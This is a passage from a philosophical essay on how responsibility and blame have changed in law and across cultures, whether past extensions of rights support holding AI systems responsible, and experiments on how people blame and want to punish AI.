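By then, critics were judging the rule by whether the loss fell on someone at fault. In a Commons debate in August 1846, also recorded in Hansard, one member imagined a stable keeper who lends an unmanageable horse to a drunken apprentice. If the horse killed someone, the keeper would not be liable, although he was at least as much to blame as the rider. But a gentleman would be liable if his horse killed someone while his servant was riding it.

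UK Parliament's *Deodands abolition* ended the forfeitures from 1 September 1846. Parliament also passed the Fatal Accidents Act that summer, which let close relatives sue whoever had wrongfully caused a death. A death could now lead to a payment to the family for a person's carelessness, instead of a payment to the Crown for an object's movement. This changed the response to harm and the conditions for having to pay, but it did not remove any kind of agent from the practice of holding agents responsible. A modern court could make a company surrender a dangerous robot on the old basis without supposing that the robot was to blame.

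### The guilty mind

Under the laws of King Alfred, in about 890, a man carrying a spear over his shoulder owed the *wergild*, the price of a man's life, to the family of any man who ran into the point and died, even if it was an accident. He owed the king a fine as well only if he did it on purpose, and he could clear himself of that charge by swearing an oath.

In 1300, Tom would have needed a royal pardon for an accidental killing, and he would have forfeited his goods even with one. Parliament abolished that forfeiture in 1828. Today he would have committed no crime if he had been reasonably careful.

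Lawyers call the mental part of a crime *mens rea*, or guilty mind. The phrase comes from the maxim that an act does not make someone guilty unless the mind is guilty, which the jurist Edward Coke quoted in his seventeenth-century account of English criminal law. In *Kinship intensity and the use of mental states in moral judgment*, Curtin, Barrett and colleagues say that this approach to guilt began to develop in Western law during the Middle Ages. It probably did become important then, but Alfred's laws show that earlier lawmakers also considered the mind. Under those laws, Tom's intentions determined whether he had to pay the king, but not whether he had to pay the family.

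Criminal punishment now usually depends on the offender's state of mind. According to *Mental states* (Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues, 2026), courts generally punish intentional harm most, then recklessness, then negligence, and usually do not punish accidents. There are many exceptions. A driver who is over the alcohol limit is guilty whatever she believed about how much she had drunk. In a civil case, a judge may hold a learner driver to the standard of a qualified one. In one English case, a man who had taken LSD killed his partner while he thought he was fighting snakes. The court convicted him because he had caused his own intoxication.

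The law has sometimes given more weight to a person's state of mind and later given it less. Under King Alfred, the owner of a dog that bit someone paid six shillings for the first bite and more for later ones. Many British and American jurisdictions later let owners off for the first bite, because they had no reason to know that the dog was dangerous. Kupfer and colleagues report that many have since made owners liable for the first bite again.

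Recklessness has a similar history. In 1981 the House of Lords held that people could be reckless about a risk they had never thought of, if it would have been obvious to a reasonable person. In 2003 it overruled that decision in the case of two boys, aged eleven and twelve, who had lit some newspapers behind a shop. The fire spread and did about £1 million of damage, which the boys had not expected. Lord Bingham wrote that it was neither moral nor just to convict someone, least of all a child, because of what another person would have foreseen.

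These are clear changes in the conditions for *legal* guilt, but they are weaker evidence that the conditions for moral blame changed. Bingham criticised the 1981 rule for convicting people who were not to blame, and he could do so only if the conditions for moral blame had not changed along with the rule.

### Agamemnon's excuse

Classicists have argued for decades over whether the conditions for moral blame were once different. In *Merit and Responsibility* (1960), Arthur Adkins held that the early Greeks had little use for moral responsibility as modern people understand it. Homer's chieftains had to win battles and protect their households. A chieftain who failed was disgraced, and good intentions did not help him much. By contrast, the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Praise and Blame* quotes Adkins's remark that "we are all Kantians now", meaning that modern Westerners, like the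 philosopher Immanuel Kant, judge people by what they will and not by how things turn out.

The British philosopher Bernard Williams disagreed. In *Shame and Necessity* (1993), he discusses two scenes from Homer. In the *Odyssey*, Telemachus leaves a storeroom door open and his enemies take the weapons inside. He says this was his own mistake and nobody else is to blame. In the *Iliad*, Agamemnon takes a captive woman from Achilles, with disastrous results. He later says he was not to blame, because Zeus and other powers had clouded his mind, but he still offers Achilles enormous compensation.

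To call the open door a mistake, Telemachus had to know the difference between doing something on purpose and doing it by accident. Agamemnon did mean to take the woman, but his excuse is that he was not in a normal state of mind, and a modern defendant might say much the same. Both excuses count against reading the scenes as evidence that the Greeks held people to account regardless of their intentions.

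Williams concluded that every idea of responsibility has four elements. Someone *causes* a bad outcome, *intends* it or doesn't, is in a normal *state* of mind or isn't, and may have to make some *response*, such as paying for the damage. He thought people can combine these elements in many ways, none of them right for every purpose. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams*, he tries in the book to separate what we think about ethics "from what we think that we think". For example, a lorry driver who kills a child through no fault of his own will feel something that a bystander doesn't, and most of us would think less of him if he shrugged it off, even though we may believe that only the will matters.

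Other scholars have objected to Adkins. *Homeric Social Values* rejects his account completely, and K. J. Dover, in *The portrayal of moral evaluation in Greek poetry*, says that he and Adkins differ substantially in their approach to the history of Greek values.

On Adkins's account, the concept of responsibility has changed since Homer, while on Williams's, people have kept the same elements but changed how much each one counts, which changes both the conditions for blame and the response. The two scenes support Williams's account, because excuses of this kind would make no sense to people who lacked the concept. But the scenes come from poems, so they can't show how often an excuse spared a real chieftain from blame.

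### Insanity after M'Naghten

Exemptions have also changed. In 1724 an English judge told a jury that a madman escaped punishment only if he understood what he was doing no more than an infant or a wild beast would. In 1843 Daniel M'Naghten, who believed that the Tories were persecuting him, shot and killed the prime minister's private secretary, apparently mistaking him for the prime minister. The jury found him not guilty because of insanity. After an outcry, the House of Lords asked the judges to explain the law.

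Their answers became the M'Naghten rules, which English courts still use. The rules require that the defendant had a "defect of reason, from disease of the mind" when he acted, and that because of it he either did not know what he was doing or did not know that it was wrong. Someone who strangles his wife in the belief that he is squeezing a lemon does not know what he is doing. M'Naghten knew that he was shooting a man, and may well have known that it was against the law, so a jury that followed these rules might have convicted him.

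Later changes have both broadened and narrowed the insanity defence. In 1954 a federal court in Washington, D.C., adopted a much broader version, which covered any crime that was the product of a mental disease, but it dropped that version in 1972. Congress narrowed the federal defence in 1984, after a jury acquitted the man who shot President Reagan. In 2020 the US Supreme Court let Kansas convict defendants whose illness kept them from knowing that a killing was wrong, as long as they intended to kill.

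These rules decide whom the criminal law leaves out, so changing them changes, at the margins, who can be held responsible. Everyone affected is human, and many could answer for themselves before they became ill. The M'Naghten rules fit a capacity-first view of responsibility, since they depend on what the defendant was able to know. But in both 1843 and 1984, the pressure for change came from an unpopular verdict rather than a discovery about mental illness.

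### Ten, twelve or fourteen

English common law treated children under seven as incapable of crime. It presumed that children aged seven to thirteen were also incapable, but the prosecution could rebut this by proving that the child knew the act was seriously wrong and not just naughty. Parliament raised the lower limit to eight in 1933 and to ten in 1963.

Until the Crime and Disorder Act 1998, a court that tried an eleven-year-old in England had to consider what that child understood about right and wrong. In 1994 two judges declared the presumption that required this outdated, partly because all children now go to school. The House of Lords restored it the next year and said that only Parliament could abolish it, which Parliament did in the 1998 Act. Courts now apply the same tests of guilt to an eleven-year-old as to an adult.

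Scotland, by contrast, raised its age of criminal responsibility from eight to twelve through the Age of Criminal Responsibility (Scotland) Act 2019. Since 2011, prosecutors had already been unable to take a child under twelve to court. But before the Act, a younger child could still go before a children's hearing, a welfare tribunal, for an offence, and the offence could appear on record checks years later. Under the Act, what an eleven-year-old does is no longer a crime, however harmful it is.

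Two parts of Australia have changed the age of criminal responsibility in opposite directions. The Northern Territory lowered it from twelve to ten in October 2024, after raising it in 2023. The Australian Capital Territory raised it from twelve to fourteen in July 2025, except for a few very serious crimes.

Like the different ages in England and Scotland, these were choices that legislatures are entitled to make about who belongs to a *legal* practice. Parents in both parts of Australia presumably kept scolding nine-year-olds for hitting their sisters.

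### Ten societies and a poisoned well

Legal rules are only indirect evidence of what people think about blame. *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions* (Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues, 2016) provides more direct evidence from a study that presented the same short stories to 322 people in ten societies on six continents. Eight were small-scale societies, including hunter-gatherers, herders and small farmers. The other two were Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, in rural Ukraine.

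Each person heard four stories, about a theft, a poisoned well, a blow and a forbidden food. Each story had several versions. In one version of the theft, for example, a man takes someone else's bag on purpose, and in another he mistakes it for his own. Other versions didn't mention his intention but gave him a motive to take the bag or a motive not to. People then rated how bad the act was, how much punishment or reward the man should get, and what others would think of him.

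Overall, the odds of a harsher rating were about five times as high when the man acted on purpose or had a motive. They were twenty times as high for theft, seven times for the poisoning, and one and a half times for the food taboo, though the food taboo result could be due to chance. Intentions mattered most in Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa. They made no significant difference overall among Himba herders in Namibia or on Yasawa Island in Fiji.

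In a second set of stories, one man hit another and had some reason for it.

| Why he hit the other man | How people judged him |
|---|---|
| The other man was attacking him. | Much less harshly in virtually every society, and with approval in Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa |
| He had to get past him to a bucket and put out a fire. | Much less harshly in virtually every society, and with approval in Storozhnitsa |
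| He thought he was stopping a fight, but the men were playing. | Much less harshly in some societies, but not on Yasawa |
| He had a history of mental illness. | Much less harshly in some societies, but not on Yasawa |
| He believed that hitting weak people toughens them. | No less harshly anywhere |

Barrett and colleagues conclude that people everywhere consider an agent's reasons in some way, but that intentions do not play the same role in every society. Even on Yasawa, a man who hit someone to put out a fire had an excuse.

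The study's results for a single story in a single place are imprecise, because with about thirty people per society, only around sixteen in each heard, for example, a version in which the thief acted on purpose or had a motive. The anthropologist Dan Sperber, in Cognition and Culture's *How not to combine ethnography and experiments*, complained of serious theoretical and methodological weaknesses and asked what, if anything, the study shows about *moral* judgment. This worry is reasonable for some of the ratings. A man who accidentally poisons a well may lose his reputation because his neighbours no longer trust him near the water, whether or not they blame him.

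The Fijian result held up in a 2019 study by Rita McNamara and colleagues, in which indigenous Fijians on Yasawa judged accidental harms more harshly than Indo-Fijians and North Americans did. When the researchers prompted people to focus on thoughts, the Yasawans' judgments shifted more than the other groups' did. So the Yasawans could take intentions into account, but may do so less by default.

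Curtin and colleagues attribute part of the variation to kinship. Where people depend all their lives on a dense network of relatives, they can often predict what someone will do from his family ties and duties, and can't easily cut ties with him anyway. Working out his intentions is therefore less useful than in a city, where people choose their partners from among strangers. Curtin and colleagues also searched a large archive of ethnographies and found rules that ignored intention, mostly for killings, in 16 of the 38 societies with relevant information. Among the Nivkh of eastern Siberia, a clan had to avenge even an accidental death.

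Since leading the ten-society study, Clark Barrett has argued that how much people care about intentions varies mostly between situations within each society (Barrett and Saxe, 2021, *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?*). He opposes dividing the world into societies that care about intentions and societies that don't. In parts of Madagascar, people believe that incest brings crop failure and death on the community even if the couple did not know they were related. But the same people distinguish carefully between killing a neighbour's chicken by accident and killing it on purpose. Americans likewise accept speeding fines for drivers who hadn't noticed their speed, and think that a company should pay for some accidents for which they would not hold an individual liable.

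Barrett and Saxe suggest another explanation for the harsh judgments of the accidental poisoner. People who rely on scarce water may think that nobody should put anything in a well without being certain it is safe. If so, they do consider his state of mind and judge him careless. Their judgment would then be much like modern judgments of the programmer who releases a worm, since both depend on how much care people expect.

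Even the food taboo result may not generalize. Kupfer and colleagues report that in more recent experiments, including one in Iran, intentions mattered as much for disgusting acts as for harmful ones when the stories made the intentions equally clear.

All of this is evidence that the conditions for blame vary between places, as Strawson expected when he allowed that the reactive attitudes take local forms. It isn't direct evidence that they change over time, because no one tested the Himba with the same stories a century ago. The stories also involve only adult humans, so the results don't show whether societies differ over who can be responsible at all.

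### Sommers and the apologetic ambassador

After a Korean-born student shot 32 people dead at Virginia Tech in 2007, South Korea's ambassador called on Korean Americans to repent and suggested a fast of 32 days, one for each victim. Many Americans were baffled, since Korean Americans had played no part in the shooting. In *Relative Justice*, Sommers (2012) uses the example to introduce his view, which he calls metaskepticism, that there is no single correct answer to when people deserve praise or blame. On this view, any philosophical theory that states the conditions of responsibility for everyone is bound to fail.

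The usual objection is that disagreement proves very little, since the earth is round even though some people think it is flat. Sommers replies that disagreements about responsibility have a different source. Children absorb their group's norms early and automatically, and different norms suit different environments. Where there are no police and thieves can easily drive off a family's animals, a family that takes revenge on any member of the thief's clan may be safer than one that waits to identify the culprit. People there need not be mistaken about the facts, so there is no reason to expect better information to make them agree with people who can call the police.

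This is a good reply to the comparison with a flat earth, but it may explain people's rules about whom to attack rather than their beliefs about who is to blame. The two can differ, and a norm can be useful without being true. Zac Cogley makes this point in his 2012 review of *Relative Justice*, using an Icelandic saga in which Sam tortures Hrafnkel, who later kills Sam's brother in revenge. The judges refuse to prosecute. Cogley thinks it plausible that they never believed the brother was responsible for the torture, and merely accepted a rule that let Hrafnkel punish Sam by killing his brother. Modern societies do something similar when they impose strict liability on people they don't blame.

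Sommers himself had given some support to this reading. In *The two faces of revenge* (2009), he distinguished norms about honour from norms about responsibility and desert, and argued that each can motivate retaliation. If Hrafnkel killed to restore his honour, we can infer little from the killing about whom he held responsible.

Cogley also observes that Sommers condemns honour killings. If a society can be mistaken about whether to kill a woman because someone raped her, its judgment that she was responsible may be part of the same mistake. It would then be odd to count that judgment as evidence that there is no truth about responsibility. Sommers can answer that people in honour cultures have debated and criticised their own norms and still kept many of them, so a universalist has to say what would change their minds.

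Cogley's last reply is that these varying practices share some elements. People nearly everywhere hold someone responsible only if they think he had some control over what happened, or that he identifies with it in some way, as members of a family identify with one another. This fits the Korean case fairly well. The ambassador did not suggest that Koreans in America could have prevented the shooting, but many first-generation Koreans felt that what one of them did reflected on all of them. It also fits the ten-society study, where even people on Yasawa accepted necessity and self-defence as excuses.

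The reply is persuasive against the idea that other societies have a wholly different concept of responsibility. It gives less support to a universal theory, because "control or identification" is a very loose condition. Under List's conditions, for example, which require control, a Korean shopkeeper in Los Angeles would not be responsible for a shooting in Virginia, even if he felt responsible. Williams accepted that the elements are the same everywhere but denied that there is one right way to combine them. Sommers could agree with him, and a universalist would have to show that some combinations are mistaken and not just unfamiliar.

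## Whether past extensions support future ones

Blame has changed over the centuries and still differs from place to place, but a practice can vary without developing in a particular direction. People who argue from votes for women to the responsibility of machines usually think that moral concern has been spreading for centuries and will probably continue to spread, and that those who resist the next step will look as bad to their grandchildren as the opponents of women's suffrage look now.

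The Irish historian W. E. H. Lecky gave the best-known early version of this idea in 1869. He wrote that people's benevolence at first covers only the family, then extends to a class, a nation, a coalition of nations and all humanity, and finally affects how they treat animals. Singer's *The Expanding Circle* (1981) uses Lecky's passage as an epigraph and tries to explain why the circle expands.

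### Singer's escalator

People can ask each other for reasons, but nobody expects a dog to explain why it threatens some strangers and welcomes others. In Singer's example, a member of a tribe says that she may take other people's nuts but nobody may take hers. "Because it benefits me" won't satisfy the others, so she needs a reason the whole group could accept, such as that the best fighters deserve more. But then anyone who fights as well deserves as much, and she will deserve less if her skill fades.

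Singer compares reasoning to an escalator, because people who step onto it can't tell where it will take them. The first people who counted by cutting notches in sticks didn't know that counting would lead to square roots. Similarly, people who agree that "it benefits me" is a bad reason within their tribe may wonder whether "it benefits my tribe" is any better between tribes. Singer thinks moral concern can justifiably stop expanding only when it includes every being that can feel pleasure or pain.

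Some of the history fits a pattern of gradual extension. Plato argued that Greeks at war should not enslave other Greeks, though they could still enslave foreigners. In 1790, France stopped confiscating the property of foreigners who died there. It soon limited the reform to citizens of countries that treated French citizens the same way, then dropped that condition in 1819. In 1870, England gave foreigners the same inheritance rights as British subjects, and Parliament let wives keep their wages.

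The argument is weakest at the step from the tribe to outsiders. Singer admits that members of a tribe need to justify themselves only to each other, and that a group often gains by ignoring everyone else. He replies that reasoning has a logic of its own. But the tribe could give a better reason than "it's ours", such as that people owe more to those who share their work and dangers. This principle is impartial in form, because outsiders can apply it to their own groups, but it does not expand the circle of moral concern. Singer would ask whether following it is best for everyone, but that question already assumes that everyone counts.

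Singer's account has a bigger problem as a basis for extending responsibility. It involves both the beings who ask for and give reasons and the beings whose interests those reasons must take into account. The escalator adds only to the second group. If a tribe starts to care about the pain of mice, the mice still cannot ask for or give reasons. Even if Singer is completely right, he has explained why people recognise more moral patients, but not why they would recognise more moral agents.

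His stopping point would also exclude a machine that felt nothing, however brilliantly it reasoned. He says that when he imagines himself in the position of a tree, he gets "a perfect blank", because nothing anyone does can matter to a tree, and nothing could matter to such a machine either.

### Inclusion as a luxury good

Edward Westermarck, a Finnish philosopher and anthropologist, attributed the wider moral circle to the growth of communities, which extended people's sympathies. Singer emphasizes reason but thinks both explanations can be true. They have different implications for the future, though, since sympathy that grew with trade and travel could shrink if these declined.

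The philosophers Buchanan and Powell, in *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, propose that inclusion depends heavily on social conditions. They compare people's hostility to outsiders to the armour of water fleas. Some species grow spines and helmets only if they detect chemical traces of predators as they develop. Armour slows a flea down and uses energy, so a flea in safe water is better off without it. Buchanan and Powell suggest that hostility similarly develops where people detect signs of attack, disease or fierce competition from other groups, and is weaker where outsiders offer trade and alliances. They call inclusive morality a "luxury good" because they expect it to be widespread and stable only where people have overcome these harsh conditions.

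Inclusion can therefore be lost. The danger need not even be real if enough people believe in it, and political leaders sometimes gain by spreading the belief. Buchanan and Powell describe a manual for teachers in Nazi Germany with instructions to teach the Golden Rule but make clear that it applied only to "racial comrades". Singer cites versions of the Golden Rule from several religions as evidence that ethical thought tends towards impartiality. The manual shows that people can keep the rule while reducing the number of people it covers.

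Buchanan and Powell offer this as an outline of a theory, and their evidence about early humans is indirect. Their account of threat fits foreigners and racial minorities better than women. Men who denied their wives property shared houses and children with them, and did not usually see them as a hostile group. So the theory is a good reason to doubt that inclusion only grows, but a less convincing explanation of the case that the argument from history starts with.

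Past extensions of rights don't yield a simple forecast about machines. People who fear that machines will ruin them may be unwilling to give them any standing, while people who find them useful and friendly may be more willing. Neither reaction would be much evidence about whether the machines deserved standing.

### Gods, ancestors and prisoners

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern, in *The Narrowing Circle*, argues that the moral circle has shrunk about as much as it has grown. Gods once had a very large place in it. The Greek historian Herodotus tells of a messenger who met the god Pan on the road. Pan complained that the messenger's city was neglecting him, and the city made amends. People in the ancient Near East gave their dead relatives food and water through tubes in the graves. Later, Europeans ground up Egyptian mummies for medicine and brown paint.

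Other groups have gained and lost protection. An early Roman law required fathers to kill badly deformed newborn sons, and later Roman law banned infanticide. In parts of northern Europe, judicial torture spread under Roman rule, declined afterwards, returned when states revived Roman law, and then declined again. Gwern also doubts that modern prisons are kinder than the floggings they replaced, and quotes an estimate that at least 50,000 men are held in solitary confinement in the United States each day.

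An obvious reply is that people stopped honouring Pan because they stopped believing in him, so nobody was excluded. C. S. Lewis similarly argued that people who stop executing witches because they no longer believe in them have not become more merciful, just as a man who puts away his mousetraps because he thinks the mice have gone is not being kind to mice.

This is a good reply, but it applies to expansions too. If people began to treat animals better because they learned that animals feel pain, their factual beliefs may have changed rather than their moral principles. It isn't fair to count such changes only when they widen the moral circle.

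People seem to hold fewer kinds of things responsible than they once did, if there is any trend at all. They used to blame gods for plagues and storms, Agamemnon blamed Zeus for his quarrel with Achilles, and courts once hanged pigs for murder. Most people in modern industrial societies now blame only human beings and organisations made up of them. Companies are an addition, at least in law. But the general tendency has been to stop looking for someone to blame when a thing without the relevant capacities does harm, and blaming machines would be progress only if they have those capacities and storms and pigs do not.

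What people say about the circle may also differ from what they do. Singer wrote in 1981 that full impartiality was only starting to be accepted in ethical reasoning and was still far from accepted in practice. He saw the first signs of a new stage in how people think about animals. Many more people have since come to say that animals matter, but farmers now slaughter more than three times as many chickens a year as they did in 1981. If farm animals were never inside the circle, as a defender of the expanding circle can argue, then factory farming hasn't narrowed it, but the change in attitudes has done little for chickens so far.

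Official gestures towards machines have meant even less. In 2017 Saudi Arabia announced that it had granted citizenship to a humanoid robot called Sophia, and Tokyo gave online "residency" to a chatbot that represented a seven-year-old boy. Chesterman describes these as publicity stunts, so they are not good evidence that moral standing has been extended to machines.

### The claims that nobody counts

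Suppose that over three centuries people made forty proposals to give a new kind of being moral or legal standing, and ten succeeded. A history of moral progress will describe the ten. Its readers may conclude that such proposals nearly always succeed eventually, though only one in four did. To estimate the next proposal's chances, they would also need to know about the thirty that failed.

Nobody has a complete list of attempts to widen or narrow the moral circle, and people would disagree about what belongs on it. Albert Schweitzer wanted ethics to include plants, and the ecologist Aldo Leopold wanted it to include the land. Peter Singer sympathises but rejects both proposals, because plants and land have no feelings to consider. If he is right, both proposals were mistakes rather than early signs of progress. People who think a foetus is a person regard legal abortion as a terrible narrowing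 of the circle, while people who disagree don't think it excludes anyone. Gwern complains that the usual story of an expanding circle "assumes its conclusion", because people call an expansion progress and define whatever a narrowing leaves out as not counting morally.

A similar bias makes the sequence of past changes seem to lead to a society's current views, because every society picks out the changes that led to them. People in almost any period could have described a trend from past errors to their own opinions and expected it to continue a little further.

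Gwern also raises a puzzle about predicting moral progress. If people know that they will come to think something is right, it is odd that they don't think so already. Someone who knew that a coin would land tails would not keep guessing heads. One possible answer is that people are slow to follow their own arguments, or that self-interest stops them. Slaveholders, for example, could foresee the end of slavery and still keep slaves. But in that case a good argument for the change already exists, and one can examine it directly instead of extrapolating from a trend.

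Correctly predicting a change in moral practices wouldn't justify it. Someone in Germany in 1932 who predicted that Jews would soon lose their rights would have been correct, but the loss would have been no less wicked. Similarly, if people do blame machines by 2050, that wouldn't show that they are right to.

### When an analogy is sound

Past mistakes about women do show that people can exclude others confidently and be wrong. That is a reason to be less confident in general. But it applies equally to rivers, thermostats and chatbots, so it can't tell anyone which present exclusion is a mistake. To pick one out, an argument by analogy would need the following:

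- **A shared feature.** The new candidate has the feature that made it wrong to exclude the earlier group.
- **A bad reason.** People exclude the candidate for a reason that has no bearing on the standing in question.
- **Evidence.** There are good grounds for thinking that the candidate meets the relevant standard.

A bad reason for denying that something can be responsible doesn't show that the denial is wrong. For example, someone who says that a thermostat can't be responsible because it is ugly gives a bad reason for a correct conclusion.

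Women had a strong claim to property rights and the vote because they had the same interest as men in how others governed them and the same ability to manage their own affairs. That ability was easy to see, since widows and single women ran farms and businesses while the law of coverture stopped wives from making contracts. Neither sex nor marriage was a good reason to deny women these rights. Responsibility differs from these rights because women already had it.

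Animals qualify as moral patients. Many can suffer, as humans can, and their nervous systems and behaviour are strong evidence of this, at least for mammals. Species alone is a doubtful reason for ignoring pain. The case for holding animals morally responsible towards humans is much weaker. The usual reason for exempting a dog is that it can't understand what people could fairly demand of it. That reason is relevant, and the evidence from dogs at play doesn't refute it.

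Whether past extensions support holding artificial agents responsible depends on the reason given for exempting them. "It's made of silicon" and "somebody built it" are weak reasons, since neither rules out understanding or control. More relevant reasons are that a system may not remember its promises, or that the reasons it gives for its actions may not be the ones that produced them. The main difficulty is evidence, since a language model's apology may only imitate human ones. The evidence was clearer for a widow who ran a farm in 1800, because she had not learned to do so by imitating records of people running farms, and her running of the farm showed that she could.

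People are also easy to fool about this. Chesterman recalls ELIZA, a program from the 1960s that posed as a therapist. Users often believed it understood them, even after being told it only rephrased what they typed. Chesterman borrows the term "android fallacy" from Neil Richards and William Smart for the temptation to treat anything that behaves socially as a moral agent.

The three views of responsibility would apply the test differently. A practice-first philosopher would ask whether a system can take part in a relationship of mutual demands, and would gather evidence by dealing with it over time. A defender of the choice view would look for evidence about the effects of blaming the system. On all three views, the historical extension of rights to women is no substitute for evidence about the system itself.

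### Whether to use the history at all

Some philosophers think that a test like this repeats the old mistake. In *Robot Rights* (2018), the American philosopher David Gunkel objects to the usual method, in which people first decide which property matters and then check who has it. The people who already have standing choose the property and judge the results. For example, officials in the American South used literacy tests to keep Black citizens from voting, and decided who had passed. Drawing on the French philosopher Emmanuel Levinas, Gunkel suggests that people encounter others and have to respond to them before knowing what those others are. He wants to keep open the question of whether today's robots have rights, and points out that earlier extensions of rights also seemed unthinkable until they happened.

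Coeckelbergh, whose account of "virtual" responsibility relies on appearances, similarly argues that moral standing grows out of relationships rather than an entity's properties. The way people treat pigs gives this view some support, since they may name one pig and keep it in the house but number another with the same abilities and send it to slaughter.

But the pig example also counts against making relationships the standard. If the pigs are equally able to suffer, the one with a number has been treated unfairly, and saying so requires knowing what pigs are like. Slaveholders had relationships with the people they enslaved, and those relationships were the problem. The literacy tests were wrong because they were dishonest and because people shouldn't have to read to have a say in their government. Someone can object to the tests on both grounds without giving up evidence altogether.

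Abeba Birhane and Jelle van Dijk reject the comparison in *Robot Rights? Let's Talk about Human Welfare Instead* (2020). They argue that robots are artefacts through which people act on each other, and so are not the kind of thing that can be granted or denied rights. They add that robots can't be dehumanised because they were never human. They also think the debate distracts from people whom machines already harm, including badly paid data labellers and people who suffer from biased software.

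Their complaint about priorities is fair, especially when a company talks about the feelings of its robots and says nothing about the people who trained them. Their general claim about artefacts is harder to defend. It is convincing for a robot vacuum cleaner, but if someone built a machine that could suffer, it would be strange to describe it as only a means by which people affect each other. Defenders of the claim would have to argue that nobody can build such a machine, which doesn't follow from calling it an artefact.

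Chesterman makes a narrower objection, warning that the analogy risks trivialising what oppressed people achieved. He adds that it ignores the difference between feeling something and simulating it. That difference matters a great deal for rights. Women and enslaved people also spoke for themselves, often at great risk, and nobody had trained them to do it. If a chatbot asked for its freedom, we would first have to find out whether the words came from its developer, its users or the novels in its training data.

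Some people compare machines with slaves without wanting to free the machines. Chesterman notes that some scholars have found a model for AI in the Roman *peculium*, an arrangement under which a slave had no legal personality but could be more than a mere agent for the master. Typically the slave managed and did business with a fund that legally belonged to the master. This might be a sensible way to organise a trading program. But Roman law relied on the judgement of enslaved people while treating them as property, so a useful legal category may be a very poor guide to what someone deserves.

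### The cost of each mistake

When the evidence is unclear, one can ask which mistake would be worse. According to Buchanan and Powell, trusting a dangerous stranger in prehistory could be fatal, while avoiding a harmless one meant only a lost chance to cooperate. They think people therefore evolved to err on the side of suspicion. If so, excluding others may feel safe even where it no longer is.

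With machines, the answer depends on whether one is asking about patients or agents.

| | Wrongly including a machine | Wrongly excluding a machine |
|---|---|---|
| As something that can be wronged | People give up useful work, money or control to protect something that feels nothing. | People may cause a great deal of suffering without noticing. |
| As something to blame | The people who built or used it may escape blame, and the victim gets an apology that means nothing. | People may take the blame for what the machine did, and nobody asks it to answer for itself. |

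Let *p* be the chance that a machine qualifies, *E* the harm from wrongly excluding it, and *I* the harm from wrongly including it. Including it has the lower expected harm when *p* × *E* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *I*, which means when *p* is greater than *I* / (*I* + *E*).

If hurting a machine that can suffer is nine times as bad as needlessly protecting one that can't, people should protect a machine when the chance that it can suffer is above 1 in 10. But wrongly blaming a machine may be worse than wrongly exempting it. Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If the same ratio held for machines, people should blame one only if they are more than about 91% sure that it is responsible. So someone could reasonably be just as cautious about blaming a machine as about hurting it.

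These numbers are only illustrations. Someone could misuse the formula to justify protecting a toaster by assuming a large enough amount of possible suffering, so it still matters whether there is any evidence that toasters feel. The formula also leaves out the number of machines, which matters because a developer could make millions of copies of a system that turned out to suffer.

The damage done by misplaced blame also depends on the law. Blaming a machine is most harmful if it lets the manufacturer avoid paying, and exempting a machine is most unfair if people instead blame a human operator who could not have prevented the harm. A rule that makes the manufacturer pay in either case would reduce both problems, even if nobody finds out whether the machine was responsible.

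## What people, courts and legislatures do when an AI system causes harm

Some American legislators want companies to pay for harm that their AI systems cause, even if the companies took reasonable care. Such a rule would settle who pays without anyone having to decide whether the system was to blame. In surveys, however, people blame AI systems, and some want to punish them. This might mean that responsibility practices are already changing.

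People may think that an AI system *caused* a harm, that it is *to blame* for the harm, or that someone should *punish* it. Research on how people respond to such harms has to separate these three judgments.

### Judges, programs and bail

Gabriel Lima, Nina Grgić-Hlača and Meeyoung Cha asked Americans about eight senses of responsibility in an early experiment, *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI*. They used the records of 100 defendants from Broward County, Florida, where a program called COMPAS had scored each defendant's risk of reoffending.

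In the first of two studies, a judge received bail advice from either a program or a human and always followed it. In the second, a program or a human judge made the bail decision alone. Each participant read eight cases, half with a program and half with a human, and rated their agreement with statements about the program or human from −3 (strongly disagree) to 3 (strongly agree). About 200 people in each study passed the attention checks. They were younger and better educated than Americans in general, and nearly 60% called themselves liberal.

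| Statement about the program or human | How the program's ratings compared with the human's |
|---|---|
| It has the task, the authority, the skills or a duty to oversee the outcome. | Lower |
| It should justify its advice or decision. | Slightly lower for advice, with no clear difference for decisions |
| It caused the outcome. | No clear difference |
| It deserves blame. | No clear difference |
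| It should compensate people who were harmed. | No clear difference |
| It deserves praise. | Lower for decisions, with no clear difference for advice |

Participants gave blame and compensation the lowest ratings, for humans as well as programs, so they blamed the program about as little as they blamed the judge. They agreed most strongly that both should justify themselves, which is close to what Shoemaker calls answerability.

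The paper explains the similar levels of blame with a theory called the path model. According to this theory, people first ask whether an agent caused a bad outcome. If it did so unintentionally, they ask whether it should have prevented the outcome and whether it could have. But participants thought the program had less of a duty and less skill than a human, so the theory seems to predict that they would blame it less. Perhaps those differences were too small to matter, or perhaps participants who said that the program "should be blamed" mostly meant that it had caused the outcome.

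The questions also left out everyone else, so participants could not say that the court should never have bought the program, or that its developer should compensate the defendants. Because the program owns nothing, a participant who agreed that "the AI program" should pay may have been thinking of the people behind it.

### The urge to punish

Lima, Cha and two other colleagues asked about punishment more directly in *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, also from 2021. Across two studies with 3,559 participants, people wanted to punish automated agents for causing harm, although they did not think the agents had mental states. They also doubted that punishment would deter the agents or give them what they deserved. They were unwilling to let the agents own assets or have physical independence, which would make the agents hard to fine or imprison.

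The participants' answers about punishing machines clearly conflict with existing law, since most serious crimes require a guilty mind and a fine requires the defendant to have money. The answers also conflict with each other. A person who wants to punish a machine but thinks that doing so would achieve nothing may be reporting an impulse she doesn't endorse, like the impulse to kick a printer. That impulse isn't a considered view that the printer is responsible, though it might still influence how a jury behaves.

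For *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* (2024), Markus Kneer and Markus Christen gave people in the United States, Germany and Japan a version of Sparrow's example of an autonomous weapon that commits a war crime. Participants were quite willing to hold the weapon morally responsible, and they partly excused the humans who worked with it. Bryson had warned that blaming machines would lead people to excuse the humans involved.

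Two experiments from 2025 complicate that warning. In a study in NEJM AI, Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked American adults to act as jurors in a case against a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed on a scan. When the radiologist had worked without AI, about 56% sided with the patient. When an AI system had also missed the bleed, 50% did, which was not a clear improvement for the radiologist. When the AI system had caught the bleed, about 73% sided with the patient.

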